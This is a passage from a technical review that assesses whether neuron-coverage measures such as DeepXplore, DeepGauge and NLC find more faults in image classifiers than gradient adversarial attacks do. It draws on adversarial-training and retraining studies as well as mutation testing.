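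Comparing sets of equal size is fair if every image takes the same effort to obtain, but ordinary test images are easy to obtain and already have labels. With ten random MNIST images, coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was at most 33.1% in all three networks. With all 10,000 test images, it was 57.7% for LeNet-1, 76.4% for LeNet-4 and 83.6% for LeNet-5. A tester can therefore raise coverage considerably just by running more of the available images, although Pei and colleagues rightly point out that even the full test set left many neurons inactive.

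### What the coverage term contributed

Pei and colleagues also ran the search on MNIST with the coverage term (λ₂ = 1) and without it (λ₂ = 0), which gives some idea of where DeepXplore's lead came from. Removing the term lowered neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points. In one run, coverage fell from 70.6% to 69.4%, while the number of images on which the networks disagreed rose from 776 to 871.

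DeepXplore's lead over adversarial inputs was about 17 percentage points if the 33.2% is a relative gain, and about 33 points if it is an absolute one. A contribution of 1.2 points would be about 7% of the smaller lead or 4% of the larger one. This suggests that most of the lead came from other parts of the method, such as the search for disagreement or the visible changes to the images.

Lighting is a plausible cause on MNIST, where nearly every image has a black background. A neuron applied to a black patch receives only zeros, so its output there is the same for every digit. If the search raises the background to 0.2, the weighted input of a neuron whose weights add up to 2 rises by 0.4 in those patches. Brightened digits could therefore activate neurons that no ordinary digit activates, even if the search ignores coverage. The comparison didn't include a fourth set of test images, brightened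 or darkened at random, which would have tested this explanation.

These percentages are only a rough guide, because the two experiments used different settings. The run without the coverage term used one dataset, a threshold of 0.25 and several hundred generated images. After that many images, the search may already have activated most of the neurons that are easy to activate, leaving the coverage term little to add. The term could contribute more in a set of 100 images. But its usual weight for image classifiers was 0.1, so it probably had less influence in the main comparison than in the experiment that tested removing it.

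Pei and colleagues think instead that the extra failing images may only repeat the same fault, while the coverage term made the images more diverse. But they measured diversity as the average distance between a generated image and its seed, adding up the absolute changes to all the pixels. Under the lighting rule, a larger distance only means that the search brightened or darkened the image more, and does not show that the images expose more kinds of fault.

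### Training on attacked images

The retraining experiment builds on adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images that keep their seeds' labels. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the usual loss with a mixture:

$$\tilde{J}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

The first term is the loss on the original image, and the second is the loss on its FGSM version. With α at 0.5, the value they used throughout, losses of 0.1 and 2.3 combine to 1.2. Nearly all of that comes from the FGSM version, so training mainly reduces the network's error on that image. The program also computes new FGSM images as training proceeds, because a perturbation that caused an error with the earlier weights may not cause one with the current weights.

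This training reduced their maxout network's error on FGSM images to 17.9%. Networks trained instead with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the FGSM images, depending on the kind of noise. Random changes mostly cancel out, as the linear calculation predicts, so they rarely produce a difficult training example.

The 17.9% probably overstates the trained network's robustness. Images that Goodfellow and colleagues generated from the original network fooled the trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than images generated from the trained network itself. Athalye and colleagues later listed this kind of result as a sign of masked gradients.

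Mądry and colleagues found in 2017 that training with FGSM at a large ε gave no robustness against PGD. FGSM produces such a narrow range of images that a network can learn to handle those and little else. They proposed training against the worst perturbation in the permitted region:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, which changes the image while the weights stay fixed. The minimum outside is the training, which changes the weights to lower the average loss on the attacked images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. Each training step has three parts:

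1. Run PGD from a random start near each image in the batch.
2. Compute the training gradient on the attacked images, using the original labels.
3. Change the weights to lower the loss on those images.

Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that this lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, even though the worst perturbation changes when the weights do. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but in the experiments the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

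PGD training uses only attacked images. Wiyatno and colleagues describe it as the 2014 mixture with α set to 0, and note that it requires more computation as the number of PGD steps grows. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10, so each weight update needed about eight gradient computations instead of one.

The resulting robustness has held up well. Mądry and colleagues' strongest attacks reduced accuracy to 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) reports accuracies of 88.79% and 44.71% after other researchers had tried for more than a year to lower them further.

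### DeepXplore's retraining test

Pei and colleagues trained LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 on the 60,000 MNIST training images, then added only 100 new images and trained for five more epochs, or passes through the data. The new images came from DeepXplore, adversarial testing or random selection. The networks labelled DeepXplore's images by majority vote. Pei and colleagues report that DeepXplore's images improved average accuracy by 1–3% more than the alternatives did.

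All three groups had the same number of new images, so a difference in quantity can't explain the result. But the reported size of the improvement is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of the networks, which Pei and colleagues list elsewhere in the paper:

| Network | Accuracy | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 98.33% | 1.67 points |
| LeNet-4 | 98.59% | 1.41 points |
| LeNet-5 | 98.96% | 1.04 points |

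No network in the table could gain 3 percentage points on the same test images. Retraining on DeepXplore's images could still leave a network 3 points more accurate than retraining on the other images, if the other images made it less accurate. But that would not explain the abstract, which reports an improvement of up to 3% in the model's own accuracy. The networks may have started this experiment with lower accuracy, or the researchers may have measured accuracy on harder images. They do not name the test set or say whether the 1–3% is relative or in percentage points.

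Higher accuracy on ordinary digits would show that training on DeepXplore's images improves the network in general. If the test set contained images like those DeepXplore generates, higher accuracy might only show that the network got better at reading brightened digits after training on them.

Random selection is also a weak baseline. These networks misclassify 1% to 2% of ordinary digits, so 100 random images would contain only one or two that a network gets wrong, whereas every DeepXplore image makes at least two networks disagree. DeepXplore's advantage over random selection may come from the difficulty of its images, whether or not neuron coverage also contributes.

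For the group with adversarial images, Pei and colleagues added 100 images, or 0.17% of the enlarged training set. Adversarial training usually uses far more. The 2014 method makes an attacked version of every training image, and these versions contribute half the loss. Over five epochs, it would use 300,000 attacked images, computed as the weights change. The DeepXplore result compares three small additions to a training set and does not show that DeepXplore's images are better than full adversarial training.

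### Accuracy with and without an attack

Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that a network classifies correctly, can be perfect while robust accuracy is zero. For example, if the second pixel of every unaltered image is 0, the linear classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (1, 10) give each of these images the same score. Both have a clean accuracy of 100% and the same ordinary loss. At an ε of 0.2, however, robust accuracy is 100% for the first and 0% for the second, and their losses on attacked images differ.

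Real networks show a similar difference. After ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had an accuracy of 99.2% on clean images but only 6.4% under FGSM. PGD training raised the accuracy under FGSM to 95.6% and lowered clean accuracy slightly, to 98.8%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell much more, from 95.2% to 87.3%. Some networks that ordinary training could make accurate were too small to learn the task under PGD, and they gave every image the same class.

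Adversarial training can also improve clean accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce their maxout network's error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger version averaged 0.78% error over five runs, compared with 1.14% without adversarial training. More recent work has also reduced the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues' record-setting network is only about one point less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network, though its training took far more data.

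Pei and colleagues report the retrained networks' gains in ordinary accuracy but not their robust accuracy, so their experiment cannot show which of the three groups became hardest to attack. Resistance to attack is the main purpose of adversarial training. Wiyatno and colleagues cite evidence that PGD training protects mainly against the types of attack used in training. A network retrained on DeepXplore's brightened digits may therefore still be vulnerable to fine noise, and one trained on fine noise may still fail when the lighting changes.

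## Whether neuron coverage finds more faults than gradient attacks

Pei and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that test sets with higher coverage also expose more faults. Later researchers checked whether coverage rises with the share of failing images in a test set, deliberately increased coverage to see how the failures changed, and retrained networks on the images each method produced. Nearly all of them counted successful adversarial attacks as faults, and researchers have since disputed this choice.

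### Adversarial images raise some coverage measures

The most favourable evidence comes from the 2018 paper that introduced the DeepGauge measures. Ma and colleagues attacked all 10,000 MNIST test digits with FGSM, the basic iterative method, the Carlini–Wagner attack and JSMA, which changes only the few pixels with the most influence on the prediction. They added each set of 10,000 attacked digits to the original test set and measured the coverage of all 20,000 images together. They did the same with 5,000 ImageNet photographs, but without JSMA, which they could not get to run on such large networks. These are some of the results:

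| Network and attack | Measure | Original images | With attacked images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4, JSMA | 10,000-multisection coverage | 39.7% | 52.3% |
| LeNet-4, JSMA | Strong neuron activation coverage | 13.5% | 27.7% |
| LeNet-4, Carlini–Wagner | Strong neuron activation coverage | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| ResNet50, basic iterative method | Neuron boundary coverage | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| VGG-19, Carlini–Wagner | Neuron boundary coverage | 2.8% | 2.9% |

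Ma and colleagues concluded that raising these coverage measures could improve fault detection to some extent, because the images that raised them were designed to make the networks fail. They added that, as in ordinary software, higher coverage does not necessarily reveal new faults.

Ma and colleagues found that DeepXplore's neuron coverage hardly changed at any of the four thresholds they tried. Pei and colleagues had blamed a similar result on adversarial testing, but Ma and colleagues blamed neuron coverage because it did not separate images that networks classify correctly from those they misclassify.

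The design is flawed, however, because adding images can never lower these measures and usually raises them, whatever the images show. The combined sets were twice as large as the originals, so some of the increase may have come from their size.

### Comparing test sets of equal size

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, tested how much coverage depends on the number of images. The first 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images covered 58.53% of the sections in a ResNet-20 network under *k*-multisection coverage. Adding 5,000 images from the Carlini–Wagner attack raised this to 63.83%, while adding the other 5,000 ordinary test images instead raised it slightly more, to 64.50%.

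In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues fixed the size of the test sets at 1,000 images. For each network and attack, they built 500 sets, each with a random number of attacked images and the rest ordinary. If coverage indicates faults, the sets with more attacked images should have higher coverage. They tested this with Spearman's correlation, which ranks the sets by coverage and by number of attacked images, then compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

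Chen and colleagues tested nine combinations of network and dataset, six of which were image classifiers. They used four attacks on each of the six, and the 24 correlations for DeepXplore's neuron coverage ranged from −0.36 to 0.34. None reached 0.4, the level they call moderate. The finer measures did little better. Over all nine combinations, *k*-multisection coverage had a negative correlation in 13 of 29 cases and at least a moderate positive one in only one. Strong neuron activation coverage did best of the five measures based on neuron activity, with at least a moderate positive correlation in five cases.

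Chen and colleagues explain that attacked images are spread over the same regions of neuron outputs as ordinary images, so counting the regions a test set reaches cannot separate the two. Li and colleagues gave a similar warning earlier in a short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019).

Surprise coverage, which depends on how unfamiliar the images are to the network, looked more promising. One version had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 on MNIST and 0.54 to 0.71 on ResNet-20, but only −0.04 to 0.19 on the two ImageNet networks. The good results also depended on an upper limit on surprise, above which images were ignored. When Chen and colleagues lowered this limit to exclude roughly the most surprising tenth of images, the correlation for FGSM images on ResNet-20 fell from 0.71 to −0.86. The most surprising images were probably the attacked ones,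 so the lower limit removed what the measure had been detecting.

Chen and colleagues also built test sets from ordinary images alone and compared each set's coverage with the share of images that the network misclassified. Of 61 correlations, 45 were not statistically significant, 13 were weakly positive and three were negative. This is a weak test because LeNet-5 gets only about 13 of every 1,000 digits wrong, so almost every set had a similar number of errors.

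Similar doubts now extend to language models. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Antidote or Placebo* that inputs causing errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise.

### Coverage and robustness

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared networks instead of test sets. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, then retrained each one three times, adding images from FGSM, JSMA or the Carlini–Wagner attack, for a total of 100 networks. For each, they measured the coverage of the ordinary test set and estimated robustness in two ways. The CLEVER score estimates how large a perturbation must be before it can change a prediction, and the Lipschitz constant limits how quickly the outputs can change as the input changes.

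Neuron coverage had a Kendall correlation between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER scores, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Kendall's correlation compares every pair of networks. Ignoring ties, a value of −0.2 means the network with higher coverage was less robust in 60% of pairs.

This result is weak evidence about whether high-coverage test sets find more faults. All networks trained on the same dataset were run on the same test set, so differences in coverage came from the networks, whose designs ranged from LeNet to ResNet-101. The same images of digits may activate a larger share of neurons in a small network than in a large one without testing the small network any better.

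The retraining results are more relevant. Dong and colleagues checked whether the added images that raised coverage most also made the networks most robust. They found no positive correlation for any coverage measure, and the only significant correlation was negative, between top-*k* neuron coverage and the CLEVER scores on CIFAR-10. But all the added images came from attacks, so the experiment does not show how images from a coverage-guided tool would have affected robustness.

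### Adding a coverage term to an attack

A correlation between existing test sets cannot show what happens when a search deliberately raises coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this by adding a new term to PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. For Carlini–Wagner, the search became

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,L(x+\delta, y) + \|\delta\|_\infty + \lambda \sum_{l} \text{KL}\big(\text{out}_l(x+\delta)\,\|\,U\big)$$

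Here *L* is low when the network misclassifies the image, and the second term keeps the perturbation small. The last term measures how unevenly activity is spread over the neurons of layer *l*. If neuron *i* produces a share $p_i$ of the total output of a layer with *m* neurons, the term for that layer is

$$\text{KL} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log(m\,p_i)$$

The penalty is zero when every neuron has the same output, and it grows as a few neurons produce more of the total. Suppose a layer's four outputs are 8, 1, 1 and 0. Their shares of the total are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the penalty is 0.75. If the search changes the image so that the outputs become 4, 3, 2 and 1, the penalty falls to 0.11. With DeepXplore's scaling, one neuron is above a threshold of 0.2 before the change and three are above it afterwards. Reducing the penalty has therefore raised the layer's coverage from 25% to 75%.

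The penalty raises coverage only indirectly, because coverage depends on where each output falls between the layer's lowest and highest. Outputs of 10, 9.1, 9 and 9 are almost even, so the penalty is close to zero, but they scale to 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and coverage is back to 25%. In the experiments, the penalty raised coverage at a threshold of 0.2 by an average of 17% relative to the original images. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, the average increases were only 4% and 7%, so coverage varied less there.

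Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, using different attack settings and values of λ from 0 to 100,000. They tested eight networks, of which four classify MNIST digits, two classify CIFAR-10 images and two steer a car. They then looked for correlations between coverage and three properties of a good test set, with 64 results for each:

| Property | Higher coverage strongly linked to a better result | Higher coverage linked to a worse result, at any strength |
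|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread of predictions over the classes | 3 | 21 |

They concluded that raising neuron coverage makes it harder to generate an effective test set. For attack success, that conclusion is too strong. The table compares strong positive correlations with negative ones of any size, and only one of the negative correlations was strong. By direction alone, 33 correlations were negative, 23 were positive and eight had no value. For the six image classifiers, 24 were negative and 20 positive, and on CIFAR-10 positive results outnumbered negative ones 11 to 5. These counts include correlations too weak to be statistically significant. They show that neuron coverage is an unreliable guide to attack success, but not that attack success usually falls as coverage rises.

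Attack success fell as λ rose, from an average of 65% without the coverage term to 53% at λ = 1 and 35% at λ = 100,000. But adding a second goal to a search usually makes it worse at the first, even if the second goal has nothing to do with coverage. A comparison with an attack that had an unrelated extra term would have shown how much of the fall was due to coverage.

The evidence on naturalness is more consistent. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured it with two automatic scores developed to judge image generators. One of them, the Fréchet Inception Distance, runs the original and altered images through a trained network and compares the average and spread of the features it detects. They left out MNIST because the scores are designed for natural photographs. No people judged the images, so the scores do not show how many still belonged to their seeds' classes. The PGD perturbations were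 also large to begin with, with an ε of 0.1 to 0.3, about three to ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255.

Neuron coverage is linked with uneven predictions because images of some classes activate more neurons than images of others. A search for coverage therefore pushes the network's predictions towards those classes. A test set made this way may activate many neurons but reveal only a few kinds of mistake.

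Harel-Canada and colleagues say explicitly that they are not calling neuron coverage useless. They note that their results show a lack of correlation, not causation, and that an earlier study found a similar result for ordinary code coverage, which is still widely used. They warn against making coverage the goal of the search, because a naive attempt to raise it can sacrifice other properties that a test set needs. Coverage could still be used to show which neurons a finished test set has not activated.

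### What retraining repairs

Yan and colleagues (2020) compared DeepHunter, the coverage-guided fuzzer, with PGD. PGD exposed more failures, and retraining on DeepHunter's images did not steadily improve the networks as coverage rose.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the study with more networks and a fourth dataset, EuroSAT, which contains satellite images. They also added FGSM and two restricted versions of DeepHunter, one limited to changing pixel values, such as by adjusting brightness or contrast or adding noise, and the other to shifting, scaling, shearing, rotating or blurring the image.

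The networks misclassified a significantly larger share of the images from gradient attacks than of those from the coverage-guided tools (p < 0.001). Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the p-value does not show how large the difference was. One would expect gradient attacks to do better, since they aim for errors while DeepHunter changes images at random. The two restricted versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.45), so rotation and blurring probably do not explain DeepHunter's weaker results.

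Yang and colleagues also tried to isolate the contribution of coverage. They split the training images into groups and processed one group at a time:

1. Apply random transformations to the images in the group.
2. Keep the images that the current network misclassifies and that raise its coverage.
3. Add these to the training set and retrain the network.
4. Move to the next group, using the retrained network.

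Yang and colleagues then ran the procedure again, keeping only misclassified images that did not raise coverage. If coverage identifies better tests, the first set of networks should have been better. They compared the two sets on 11 measures, such as the share of attacked images misclassified and the confidence of the wrong answers, and found no significant difference on any of them (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487). This is the most direct test of coverage in these studies, because both groups of images came from the same tool and the same transformations, but it does not prove that the two kinds of image are equally useful.

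Gradient attacks produced a higher failure rate, but the coverage-guided tools were not redundant. Yang and colleagues found that training networks on images from gradient attacks made them less accurate on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024). Training on DeepHunter's images also did not repair the failures that gradient attacks had found.

Yan and colleagues had seen the first of these effects and suggested that gradient attacks cannot imitate rotation or blurring. That is probably not the whole explanation, because training on attacked images did not help more against the DeepHunter version that only changes pixel values.

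The two methods therefore seem to expose different kinds of fault. Gradient attacks find sensitivity to faint patterns, while changes in brightness or contrast may cause errors unrelated to those patterns. Suppose PGD makes a network fail on 900 of 1,000 seeds and DeepHunter makes it fail on 200. If retraining removes most of PGD's failures but none of DeepHunter's, a tester who chose PGD for its higher count would miss the 200 failures that DeepHunter found.

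Yang and colleagues conclude that the methods uncover different defects "even using the same image transformations", but the transformations were not really the same. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 40 levels changes only pixel values, but it far exceeds the 16-level limit they set for the gradient attacks, so training on those attacks would never include it.

The experiment also does not show that coverage was responsible for finding the second kind of fault. Random changes in brightness or rotation, chosen without measuring coverage, might have exposed the same errors. The retraining comparison makes this more likely, since retraining on images that added no coverage did not produce significantly worse networks. A tester who wants to find both kinds of fault therefore has better reason to use varied transformations than to select them by neuron coverage.

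### A coverage measure without thresholds

These negative results mostly concern measures that divide each neuron's outputs into regions and count the regions reached. NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, has no such regions and adds up the variation in each layer instead:

$$\text{NLC} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l} \big|\text{cov}(n_i, n_j)\big|$$

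Layer *l* has $m_l$ neurons, and cov($n_i$, $n_j$) is the covariance of two of those neurons' outputs, which is large when they rise and fall together. The covariance of a neuron's output with itself is its variance. NLC outperformed the earlier measures in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC is not really a coverage measure, because it can fall when a tester adds images. For example, if a layer has two neurons whose outputs are (1, 1) for one image and (3, 3) for another, both variances and the covariance are 1, so NLC is 4/4 = 1. Adding two images with outputs of (1, 3) and (3, 1) gives the test set every combination of low and high outputs. But the neurons no longer vary together, so the covariance drops to zero and NLC falls to 2/4 = 0.5.

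Yuan and colleagues had noticed that the value can fall and proposed updating it only when new images raise it. Kim and colleagues show that the result then depends on the order of the images. In their example, a neuron outputs 10 and −10 for one pair of images and 5 and −5 for another. If the tester runs the first pair first, the variance is 100. The second pair would lower it, so the measure ignores that pair. If the tester runs the second pair first, the variance starts at 25 and rises to 62.5, which is the variance across all four images.

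They measured this effect by shuffling whole test sets 20 times and comparing the highest and lowest values of NLC. The gap was between 0.84% and 4.22% on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and between 7.46% and 10.42% on ImageNet. A tester comparing two test sets whose NLC values differ by 5% could therefore get the opposite ranking just by reordering the images.

NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Because it adds up all the layers, those with large outputs can dominate the total. In every case that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of it. They suggest reporting each layer separately and replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which better reflects the shape of the distribution. They acknowledge that the result would still depend on the order of the images and could still fall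 as more are added. Measures that count regions avoid both problems, because a region stays counted once an image has reached it.

### Adversarial examples as stand-ins for faults

Kim and colleagues also dispute how Yuan and colleagues decided that NLC was better than other measures. Yuan and colleagues had ranked several test sets in advance and checked which measures reproduced the ranking. They required successful PGD and Carlini–Wagner images to have higher coverage than the ordinary test set, and many older measures met this requirement. They then perturbed 1,000 test images without changing the network's predictions, and required this set to have lower coverage than the full test set of 10,000, because it was smaller and caused no new errors. Only NLC met this second requirement.

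According to Kim and colleagues, neither requirement is justified, because coverage and revealing faults are different things. In ordinary software, a single test may trigger a crash after running only a small part of the program, and a large set of tests may run nearly all of it and pass. A test set made only of adversarial images may likewise reveal many faults but leave most of the network's normal behaviour untested.

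They also argue that the perturbed images could be useful even though the predictions stayed the same. The perturbations push images closer to the boundaries between classes, where a later version of the network is more likely to make new mistakes.

To test this, they used mutants, which are networks with faults deliberately added to imitate common developer mistakes. A test set kills a mutant if it reveals that the mutant behaves differently from the original network. Of 101 mutants for CIFAR-10, the ordinary test set killed 44 and the perturbed images killed 46. The perturbed images were supposedly the weaker test set but did at least as well here, which undermines a ranking that Yuan and colleagues had treated as certain. A difference of two mutants on one dataset does not show that perturbed images make better tests.

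The broader objection is that a neural network can have many faults that no adversarial attack would reveal. It may misclassify ordinary or borderline images, and developers also count mistakes in the training code or badly chosen training settings as faults. Kim and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, coverage studies have rarely tested any of these faults.

This affects the negative studies as well as the favourable ones. If a fault is defined as a successful attack, a method that maximises the loss has an advantage, just as DeepXplore did when Pei and colleagues compared test sets by neuron coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues equated fault detection with attack success, and most of Chen and colleagues' test sets contained attacked images. Their results are good evidence that neuron coverage is a poor guide to adversarial examples, but weaker evidence about other faults. Still, none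 of these studies shows that neuron coverage finds other faults any better.

Kim and colleagues accept one of Yuan and colleagues' experiments, in which NLC guided a tool that generates test images. They recommend evaluating coverage measures either this way or on faults that developers have encountered. No comprehensive benchmark of such faults exists yet, so they recommend mutants as a substitute.
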